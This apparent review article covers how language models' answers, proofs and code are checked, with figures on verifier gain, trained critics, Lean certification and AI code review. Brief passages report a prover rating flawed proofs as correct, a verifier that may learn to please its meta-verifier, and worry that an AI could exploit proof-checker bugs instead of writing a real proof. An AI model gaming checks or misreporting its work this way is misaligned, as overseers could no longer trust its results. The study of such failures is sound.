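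Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, verifying first raised accuracy on GSM8K from 84.2% to 88.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90.9% to 95.8% for Qwen2.5-14B. The gains on GPQA were smaller, at 1 to 5 percentage points, because noticing a condition doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks. The prompt made responses about 20% to 50% longer. With it, Gemini 3 Pro, a strong reasoning model, made about 30% fewer errors on GPQA's hardest subset, reaching 94.9% accuracy.

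A wrong answer in the prompt helps here, although wrong drafts often do harm, perhaps because this guess comes with no reasoning to copy and appears in the user's message. Tsui found that models correct errors there much more readily than in their own turn.

The method turns some right answers into wrong ones, especially with small models. In one problem about eggs, a model rejected the guess, then counted the three eggs in each omelette twice and answered 21 dozen instead of 7. Wu and Yao suggest accepting an answer only when the model reaches it both with and without the guess.

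Unlike Qin and colleagues, they compared their method directly with self-correction. A guess of "1" makes no sense for a programming task, so the model first wrote an answer in the usual way. In one condition, they then gave the model its answer and reasoning and asked it to reflect and improve. In the other, they gave it only the answer and asked it to check the answer and solve the task again.

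| Llama 3.1 8B, tasks solved (%) | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) | API-Bank level 1 (software tools) | API-Bank level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 81.1 | 56.8 | 55.1 | 38.6 |
| Self-correction, with the earlier reasoning | 85.9 | 56.2 | 63.9 | 55.6 |
| Verify and solve again, without it | 90.2 | 61.5 | 64.0 | 57.1 |

Both of the lower rows test checks made after a draft exists. Leaving out the earlier reasoning improved results by about four to five points on the programming tasks but made little difference on API-Bank, where the reasoning was short. The prompts also differed in wording, so hiding the reasoning may not account for the whole gain.

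Wu and Yao tested only problems that have an answer, and their explanation doesn't extend to problems with missing premises. In the pump problem, a guess of 1 hour conflicts with the 600 litres in the tank. Checking that guess would bring in the tank's size and the 100 litres removed in the first hour, but the draft answer of "6 hours" already uses both. The draft is wrong because it assumes a constant rate, which the problem doesn't state, and testing a guess against the stated conditions gives no reason to drop that assumption.

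## Second models and trained critics as checkers

Many of the checks described so far use the model that wrote the draft. A second model may have different tendencies, and developers can also train a model specifically to find faults. Either could detect an assumption that the first model would miss, unless the checker makes the same assumption.

### Verifier gain

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which models checked their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. A family is a line of related models from one developer, such as Llama 3 or Qwen3. The study covers 37 open models and nine sets of questions, on subjects including grade-school mathematics, Sudoku, science and general knowledge. The main results on checking come from 21 of the models, which have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters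 and were trained further after their initial training on general text.

To compare checkers, the researchers imagine a solver that keeps answering a question until the checker accepts an answer. They reason that, in the long run, the share of returned answers that are right will equal the checker's precision, meaning the share of accepted answers that are right. This leads to their measure:

verifier gain = checker's precision − solver's accuracy.

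As in the second section, let *p* be the share of wrong answers, and let *a* and *b* be the rates at which the checker accepts right and wrong ones. Its precision is (1 − *p*)*a* / *s*, where *s* = (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb* is the share of all answers it accepts. Subtracting the solver's accuracy, 1 − *p*, gives

gain = *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) / *s*.

The gain can't exceed the solver's error rate, *p*, so a solver that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points. The table compares two invented checkers for a solver that is right 70% of the time.

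| | Lenient checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 95% | 70% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80% | 20% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 72.5% | 73% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 73.5% | 89.1% |
| Verifier gain | 3.5 points | 19.1 points |
| Average attempts per accepted answer | 1.1 | 1.8 |

The two checkers are about equally accurate, but the strict one is far more useful if extra attempts take little compute. This is why Lu and colleagues advise against choosing a checker by its accuracy.

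Verifier gain can overstate the benefit of resampling when some questions are much harder than others. Suppose a solver is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Across all answers, the solver's accuracy is 50% and the checker's precision is 90%, so the verifier gain is 40 points. But a system that resamples until the checker accepts is right on about 99% of the easy questions and only 50% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 74%, a gain of 24 points.

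Lu and colleagues ran the resampling for 144 solver-checker pairs, allowing up to ten attempts per question. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more in practice, so the measure ranks pairs well even if it overestimates how much they improve.

### Checking within and across families

Models gained most when a model from another family checked their answers, and least when they checked their own. Better solvers were more accurate checkers overall. Compared with weaker solvers, though, they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

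The strong reasoning models, in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. After reasoning training, Qwen models gained less from checking themselves than they had before, but became more useful as checkers for models from other families.

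Differences in ability may explain some of this pattern. A strong solver's errors are mostly on problems it can't solve, so it is unlikely to recognise them. When the same model checks answers from other families, many of the wrong ones come from weaker solvers and are on problems it can solve easily. The averages across families don't control for the solver's ability.

In a second analysis, the researchers directly measured how similar the solutions of 12 of the smaller models were. They converted each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared two models' lists on the same problems. The more similar the solver's and checker's solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. For pairs from different families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose. These are correlations, and two models that are both good at a task will tend to write similar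 solutions, but the results support choosing a checker that approaches problems differently from the solver.

Checking produced the largest gains on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles, where testing a proposed answer can be easier than finding one. The gains were smaller on tests of science, social science and everyday knowledge, because a checker can't confirm a fact it hasn't learned.

Lu and colleagues used only questions that have right answers, so they didn't measure whether a model from another family would flag an unsupported assumption such as the pump's constant rate.

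### Asking a model how sure it is

A self-check can still provide a measure of confidence that helps a system decide when to withhold an answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this on five small models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, then judged its answer "True" or "False". The probability it gave to "True" served as its confidence.

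Phalod compared this with two scores that need no second prompt and are calculated from the probabilities the model gives to each option's tokens. One score averages the logarithms of those probabilities, which removes the effect of the option's length, and the other adds the logarithms up. The table shows how often each measure gives more confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, where random guessing would score 0.5.

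| | ARC: average | ARC: self-check | ARC: total | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: self-check | TruthfulQA: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |
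| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |

The self-check worked well for three of the models on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. When Qwen2.5 7B answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, 12.1% of its answers were wrong using the self-check to measure confidence, compared with 14.8% using the total score and 36.2% using the average. But when it answered 80% of the questions, the total score did better than the self-check, with 23.5% of answers wrong compared with 27.1%.

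On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, the self-check never beat the total score. TinyLlama gave higher confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. A model that has learned a misconception will probably also mark it as correct, although Phalod notes that the two tests differ in several other ways.

The poor result for DeepSeek's model is weak evidence about reasoning models in general. The model answered only 27.8% of the ARC questions correctly, where guessing would get about 25%, probably because the test gave it no room to write out its reasoning.

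### Making an answer survive questioning

*Trust but Verify* tests current models with a more demanding kind of check. In Prover-Verifier Deliberation, a method by Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), one model defends an answer and another questions it:

1. The prover chooses an answer and supports it with three to five short claims and a paragraph of reasoning.
2. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the claim it finds most doubtful.
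3. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer, and the verifier judges again, up to 12 times.

The system treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. It can withhold other answers or pass them to a stronger model or a person. Sedoc and colleagues tested the method on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of expert knowledge.

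| Prover and verifier | Accuracy on all questions (%) | Accepted unchanged (%) | Accuracy of accepted answers (%) | Accuracy of the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPQA Diamond** | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles | 78.8 | 63 | 83.9 | 70.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.8 | 77 | 84.2 | 52.2 |
| The same pair, at least one challenge | 79.8 | 65 | 89.9 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 77.8 | 43 | 97.6 | 62.8 |
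| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 94.4 | 57 | 97.3 | 90.7 |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.1 | 31 | 15.2 | 22.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0 | 67 | 41.4 | 37.1 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.6 | 52 | 59.0 | 31.0 |

On GPQA Diamond, Haiku, acting as a separate verifier, picked out the doubtful answers better than Sonnet did on its own. Haiku is the smaller model, so greater ability can't explain its advantage. When Sonnet wrote and checked its answers in a single response, it accepted every answer until the prompt required at least one challenge.

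Sedoc and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which Sonnet answered each question eight times and they kept only the unanimous answers. These covered 72% of the questions and were right 91.5% of the time, a higher accuracy than in any of the three Sonnet rows for GPQA Diamond. Voting needs eight calls to the model, compared with about three for the basic protocol and six for the stricter one. Accuracy was highest, at 96.3%, on the 54% of questions where Sonnet's votes were unanimous and Haiku also accepted the answer under the stricter protocol.

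On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers Haiku accepted were right less often than the others. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenges what it half recognises and accepts what it can't judge. They describe such a collapse in the check as a warning that needs no answer key, but finding it requires one, since the researchers had to know which accepted answers were right, and a user with new questions would see only Haiku's verdicts.

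*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), a follow-up on people questioning a model, works out when repeated checks justify trust. Each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however the model replies. Suppose a check passes a false claim at most half the time and a true one at least 98% of the time. Five checks then pass a false claim at most about 3% of the time and a true one at least 90%. Twenty checks pass almost no false claims but could reject a third of the true ones.

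A language model acting as verifier offers no such guarantee. Splitting an answer into claims might isolate "the pump removes 100 litres in every later hour", and a good verifier would then check whether the question states it. But a verifier that treats the claim as obvious will pass it in every round of checking.

### Critics trained on labelled steps

Developers can also try to train better judgment into the checker. Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Critic-CoT*, taught Llama 3 70B to criticise worked solutions one step at a time. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the first training critiques, marking each step correct or incorrect and giving reasons. Software then used the answer key to decide which critiques to keep:

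- If the solution's answer was wrong, the critique had to mark a step as incorrect, and a new attempt from that step had to reach the right answer.
- If the solution's answer was right, the critique had to mark every step as correct.

The trained model then criticised its own solutions, and the software filtered those critiques in the same way to produce more training data.

The second rule discards any objection to an unsupported assumption that leads to the expected answer. If the key for the pump question is "6", the rule drops a critique that objects to the constant rate and keeps one that approves the whole solution. Zheng and colleagues read 100 approvals from the GSM8K training set and 100 from the training set for MATH, a collection of competition problems. All the GSM8K approvals were sound, but 8% of the MATH approvals had missed a flawed step.

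| Llama 3 70B, accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH, 500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, before training | 89.6 | 50.4 |
| One answer, after training | 91.7 | 57.6 |
| With criticism and revision | 93.3 | 57.8 |
| Majority vote over 96 answers | 94.8 | 64.6 |
| The same vote, without answers the critic rejects | 95.4 | 66.6 |

Learning to criticise improved the model's first answers, which accounts for nearly all of the single-answer improvement on MATH. Revising those answers added 0.2 points, or one problem out of 500. Using the critic to remove answers before a vote added 2 points with 96 answers and 3 points with 512.

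A critic can find nearly every error and still make the final answers worse. One version, trained only on GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, caught 93.7% of the wrong MATH solutions, but more than a third of its objections were to solutions with right answers, and revision lowered accuracy from 53.2% to 41.2%. A version trained only to revise also lost accuracy when it revised.

A process reward model gives each step a score without explaining what is wrong. The best-known early example is in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023. They trained a model on about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps, then used it to choose among 1,860 solutions to each problem. It chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 72.4% for a verifier trained only on whether final answers were correct and 69.6% for a majority vote.

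Human judgments of steps are expensive, so some later developers have scored a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer. A step that assumes a constant rate would score very well by this method, because it leads to the answer in the key. Human labellers could mark it down, but only if they regard an unstated assumption as an error.

Zheng and colleagues also trained a model to label steps without giving reasons, as a rough imitation of a process reward model. It caught 35.9% of the wrong MATH solutions, compared with 73.7% for the full critic, but 80.2% of its objections were justified, compared with 66.1% for the critic. Writing out reasons made the critic object more often, and some of the extra objections were wrong.

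### Training the second attempt

SCoRe, a method that Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, trains a model to correct its own answers without a separate critic. The model answers a question, receives a general instruction to look for errors, and answers again. SCoRe trains it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many responses and training makes those with higher rewards more likely.

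If training only rewarded right answers, the model could learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it. SCoRe therefore trains the model in two stages. The first stage rewards the second answer while keeping the model's first answers close to what they were before training. The second stage rewards both answers, and adds a bonus when the model corrects a wrong answer and a penalty when it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

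A second attempt lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH by 11.2 points before this training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. This comparison directly measures whether checking improves the final answer, and it shows that developers can train a model to stop making its answers worse when it revises them. But the reward again depends on the answer key, so the training could penalise a model for withdrawing an unsupported "6 hours".

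### CriticGPT and planted bugs

CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, reads a request and the code that ChatGPT wrote for it, then lists the problems it finds. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained it mainly on ChatGPT code to which paid programmers had added subtle bugs (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The programmers described each bug and tried to make sure that an existing critic would miss it at least once in three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a second model to predict these ratings, and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that this model would rate highly.

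The planted bugs gave the raters something definite to look for. Without them, raters disagreed more about which critiques were good, and critics trained on those ratings performed much worse.

CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the programmers who reviewed the same code. These programmers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per example, but they made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. For bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred critiques by models to those by people in 63% of cases. A person had already noticed each of these bugs, so the set probably left out the hardest to find.

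CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also contained more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by changing how strongly the system favoured long critiques, but they did not know which setting would be best for training.

Programmers who started from CriticGPT's comments and could edit or delete them wrote more complete reviews than programmers working alone. Their reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time. This is a modest advantage, since 50% would mean no difference.

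The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the example with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. It also means that about three-quarters of the reported problems were minor, mistaken or unconvincing.

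None of these experiments measured whether the critiques led to better code. McAleese and colleagues write that the ideal test would train one coding model with the critic's help and another without it, but that this would be too expensive. They assumed instead that catching more bugs would improve training.

CriticGPT receives the user's request, so it could in principle flag a choice the user never asked for. But the researchers gave it only the largest block of code in ChatGPT's response, without the surrounding text. If ChatGPT had written "I assume the input is never empty" above the code, CriticGPT couldn't have distinguished that stated assumption from an unstated one. Raters also judged critiques mainly by whether they found a known bug, which doesn't cover reasonable design choices the user didn't request.

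Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, later wrote that CriticGPT was not suitable for practical use. OpenAI's newer code reviewer can search a whole project and run code. Its comments led to a code change 46% of the time when OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, had written the code entirely, and 53% of the time when people had written it. These rates are closer to a measure of results than ratings of the critiques are, although a programmer can act on a comment without improving the program.

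### A verifier that trains a prover

A mathematical proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier on scores from human experts. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. Its reward in training is 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts' score.

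A verifier can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invents the faults it lists. The researchers trained another model, called a meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this judgment, so that invented faults lowered the reward. The average quality of the verifier's fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also supplied these quality ratings, so the verifier may partly have learned to write lists that the meta-verifier rates highly, rather than more accurate ones.

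Shao and colleagues next trained a prover, a model that writes proofs, using the verifier's score as its reward. When asked to assess its own work, the prover tended to rate a proof as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in it. They therefore trained it to write an honest assessment after each proof. The proof's score counts for 76% of the reward and the assessment for 24%, so a worthless proof earns 0.24 if the prover accurately rates it as worthless and nothing if it rates it as perfect.

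For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 assessments of each. It then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 assessments, for up to 16 rounds. Human experts marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for university students. The best human score on that Putnam was 90.

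People outside the system graded these final proofs, so the results are better evidence than ratings of the critiques alone. But the results don't show how much the checking contributed, because the researchers did not compare this procedure with using the same computing power to write new proofs and choose among them in a simpler way.

Of the training signals described here, this one is best suited to catching unsupported assumptions. The experts mark down a proof for an unjustified step even if its conclusion is true, whereas an answer key would give it credit. The signal has two weaknesses. Contest problems normally state everything a solver needs, so the verifier gets little practice with questions that leave something out. And in the last two rounds of training, software replaced the human experts and gave a proof full marks if repeated checks found no confirmed fault.

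Repeated checks help only with faults that the verifier sometimes detects, because a fault it always misses will pass every check. If it misses a particular fault 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that the fault survives 64 checks is about 0.1%.

### Errors shared between models

Adding different models to a check also doesn't help when they all make the same mistake. Suppose every checker misses an unsupported assumption on 30% of questions. If their errors are independent, two checkers both miss it on 9% of questions, and ten all miss it on about six questions in a million.

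Now suppose that on 20% of questions the assumption is so familiar that every checker misses it, and that each checker independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each checker still misses 30% overall, but two checkers now both miss the assumption on 21% of questions, and adding more checkers can't bring that figure below 20%. The assumption that the pump runs at a constant rate could easily be one of the familiar ones, since schoolchildren and language models both tend to assume that quantities are proportional.

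Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, argues that a second language model is external to the first but not independent of it, because the same kind of process produces both models' errors. He therefore puts a check by a second model on the lowest of six levels, together with a model's own assurance that it is right. Running a program or measuring something in the world ranks higher, because errors in those checks have a different cause.

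Yin offers this as an argument and doesn't measure how often models make the same errors. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that independence is a matter of degree, since the more a checker's solutions differed from the solver's, the fewer wrong answers it accepted. Models from different developers can still share a weakness. In the grading test in the previous section, reasoning models from several companies all passed some flawed solutions whose final answers were right.

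OpenAI's code reviewer uses the same underlying model as Codex, which may make it worse at finding bugs in Codex's code. Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer code with known bugs and varied how much computation it could use. It found a larger share of the bugs in code written by people than in code written by Codex, and with less computation its performance fell faster on Codex's code.

The model may be worse at detecting the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, or the bugs in Codex's code may be harder to find. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and it may also underestimate the problem. An earlier version of the reviewer found all the known bugs, which people then confirmed, so the test couldn't include any bug that both versions miss.

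## Checking in mathematics, software and agents in use

A language model that checks another model's work may share that model's assumptions. A proof checker avoids this problem in mathematics because it is an ordinary program that tests every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. But it can't check whether the theorem is the one somebody meant to prove.

### What Lean guarantees

According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. A person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's programming language. A small part of the software, called the kernel, then checks that the conclusion follows from the stated definitions and from axioms, the basic assumptions that mathematicians accept without proof.

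The kernel examines only the finished proof, so it doesn't matter how anyone found it. An AI system may have spent a long time building on a bad guess. If the final proof still depends on that guess, the kernel rejects the proof unless it justifies the guess or the guess is among the theorem's stated conditions or the axioms. The argument that later checks come too late therefore doesn't apply here.

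Suppose somebody writes the pump question as a theorem in Lean, stating that if a tank holds 600 litres and a pump removes 100 litres in the first hour, the tank is empty after 6 hours. Lean's kernel will reject any proof, because the conclusion doesn't follow. If the author adds the condition that the pump removes 100 litres in every hour, the proof is easy. The assumption is now in the theorem where a reader can see it, but Lean can't determine whether the user meant to grant it.

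Formal proofs used to take too much labour to be practical for most purposes. Hales writes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. AI had generated 13 million lines of Lean for it in 11 days.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function, a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It concerns the function's zeros, which are the inputs at which its value is 0. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof in 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could have read that much code in a day, but the communities around Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day. Their joint statement, *Lean verification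 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), lists four things they had confirmed:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, which means that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported the same result.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Volunteers put Mathlib's version in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that it matched the theorem in Alpöge's code.
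4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

The fourth test used several checkers because any one of them could contain a bug. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner recalls that people found bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers that year, as AI models became good at looking for them. Some users worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner has not seen one do so unless somebody asked it to. Breitner wrote one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof, and it comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

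Another test checks a proof for unsupported assumptions. Anyone writing in Lean can declare a new axiom, and Lean will accept whatever follows from it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the axioms behind the main theorems and finds only Lean's three standard ones. Sutherland ran these checks with an AI assistant, Claude Code, but the results came from ordinary programs that other people could rerun.

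People still had to judge the formal statement, which fits on two lines. The statement is that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. An extra condition requiring the real part to be 1/2 would have made the theorem trivial, and Lean would have accepted a one-line proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work that put the statement into Mathlib. This happened well over a year before the proof appeared, so the people who wrote the statement could not have adjusted it to suit the proof.

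The certification is very strong evidence that this proof is right. It doesn't show how often formal checking exposes a bad assumption in AI-written mathematics, since that would require a count of failed attempts.

### Statements that don't match the theorem

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case for human readers because Mathlib already contained everything needed to state it. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean mathematics blog Xena, describes harder cases.

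Its simplest example is a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The formal version leaves out the word "positive". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, but no proof of it can pass. An author would probably discover this mistake when trying to prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a theorem weaker is more dangerous, because Lean may accept the proof.

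Some statements also take a lot of reading to check. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large area of algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them. The proof makes it unlikely that an error in the definitions made the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence that no error made the theorem less general than intended.

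Readers may also assume that a Lean file covers more than it does. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the Lean file doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result, so a reader who assumed it did would be relying on their own unsupported premise.

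### Checking the Erdős problems in ordinary language

Most mathematical arguments are still written in ordinary language, and a language model can check those too. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini on 700 questions from the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, all listed as open in a public database. An AI verifier checked the proposed solutions first, and people then examined those it passed.

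| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions the AI verifier passed | 212 |
| Solutions that people could grade clearly | 200 |
| Flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but for a misread question | 50 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |

A first round of human filtering reduced the 212 solutions to 27, which went to experts for closer review.

Of the 200 gradable solutions, 137 were wrong even though the verifier had passed them. A perfect check of the logic would have removed these but kept the other 63, and 50 of those answered the wrong question. The Fermat example shows how a sound argument can do this. If the theorem is read as allowing zero, it has a valid one-line refutation.

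The system settled 13 problems, five of them with solutions that appeared to be new. The other eight already had solutions in the literature, so people also had to check whether a result was new. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed "open" because they were obscure rather than difficult.

The verifier saved reading, since people had to look at 212 solutions instead of up to 700. The number of good solutions it rejected can't be determined from this count, and neither can its false acceptance rate, which depends on how many of all the proposed solutions were unsound. Estimating either would require experts to also grade a random sample of the rejected solutions.

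Writing a question in Lean before an AI system starts can prevent the system from misreading it. Adamczewski and Bloom did this in *FrontierMath Erdős* with 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. Each of five AI systems had a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. That rate is weak evidence of how much Lean helps, because the problems were harder than those Gemini had settled. The person who writes the formal question can also make a mistake, but people need to find it only once, however many proofs they receive.

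### Code that passes its tests

Few software projects have a complete formal statement of what the program should do. Developers mostly rely on tests. Each test runs the program on some input and compares the result with what the test's author expected, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

*From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (2025), a report on using AI to repair software in industry, describes a bug report about a program that changed "mb" to "m2" at the start of a word when it should have done so at the end. An AI-generated repair passed every test but was incorrect. The request was clear, but the tests covered only part of it and could not distinguish this repair from the correct one.

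An AI system can also write the test. In a case from *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a generated test failed on the original program and passed after an agent's repair, as a good test should. But the test covered only one of the required behaviours, and the repair failed the project's official tests. A pass is evidence only for the behaviour that the test examined.

Other rules may not be written down. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes repairs that follow the user's instructions and pass the tests but break a policy known only to specialists in the field. It recommends recording each rejected repair with the reason, so that future tests can enforce the rule.

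*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents avoid problems that a task doesn't mention. A coding agent is a language model that can read a project's files, edit them and run programs. The researchers collected 212 cases from 35 open-source projects in which a developer's change worked as intended but introduced a defect that somebody later fixed.

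A contributor to Pytest, a program for testing Python code, changed how it recognises virtual environments, which are separate folders of installed software. The new version looked for a standard marker file, but environments made with the popular tool conda don't contain that file. The change still passed its tests and a human review. Users reported the failures 23 days later.

The researchers gave each agent the original task without mentioning the later defect, then ran both the original tests and the tests from the later fix.

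| Average over 11 models | Share of cases (%) |
|---|---|
| Passed the original tests | 60.7 |
| Passed them and also avoided the later defect | 14.8 |
| Succeeded when told about the defect | 91.2 |

Only about a quarter of the solutions that passed the original tests also avoided the defect. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed the tests and avoided the defect in 24.5% of cases. An instruction to anticipate problems raised its score by 11.3 points, but such instructions often made agents worse at the original task. Popular sets of instructions for reviewing code didn't help.

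These figures don't apply to ordinary programming tasks, because the researchers chose only cases in which the original developer had missed something, so those developers would all score zero. The agents therefore avoided some defects that had got past both the author and the project's reviewers. The 91.2% shows that they could usually write the right code once they had the missing fact, although telling them about a defect also removes the hardest part of the work, noticing it.

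### Correcting a false premise just before submission

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, traced defects in code back to what agents had written in their reasoning. They studied 400 runs by four open reasoning models. In 188 runs, the final patch (the set of changes to the code) was incorrect, and in 127 of those runs they could link a defect to a false claim. For example, one agent wrote that a program already handled every numbered email field, when it handled only the first two.

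The researchers then replayed such runs and corrected the false claim just before the agent submitted its work. The agent fixed the linked defect in 89.0% of cases, usually with a small revision. It had already built its patch on the false claim, and the patch was still in place, so this is good evidence against the strong version of the view that checks come too late. By contrast, the small reasoning model that Jiang and colleagues studied rarely corrected an early error after being told roughly where it was. Wang and colleagues told the agent exactly what was false, which may explain much of the difference.

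A working checker would have to find that claim by itself. False claims also appeared in 96.7% of the successful runs, usually without doing harm, and only about one in 26 of the false claims in failed runs led to a defect that the researchers could trace. A checker that flagged every false claim would therefore flag many that had no effect on the result. Correcting one harmful claim led to a completed task in only 11.5% of the replays, because other defects remained or the tests didn't cover the behaviour that the agent had fixed.

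The models were also wrong in 13.5% of their claims about how the existing program worked, compared with 5.5% of their claims about what the task required. A checker given only the request would be unable to detect many of the errors about the program.

### AI code review in use

Many software teams now have an AI system comment on proposed code changes before they accept them. Researchers have measured how developers respond to these comments, which is easier than finding out whether a comment was right.

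*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined how developers responded to CodeRabbit, a commercial code-review tool. Developers accepted 36.4% of its reviews, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%. Among comments reporting that the code would not work properly, developers rejected 35.8% as invalid. This is the closest figure to a false-alarm rate, although developers can also wrongly dismiss real bugs. Other rejected comments conflicted with a project's coding practices, so they might have been reasonable for a different team.

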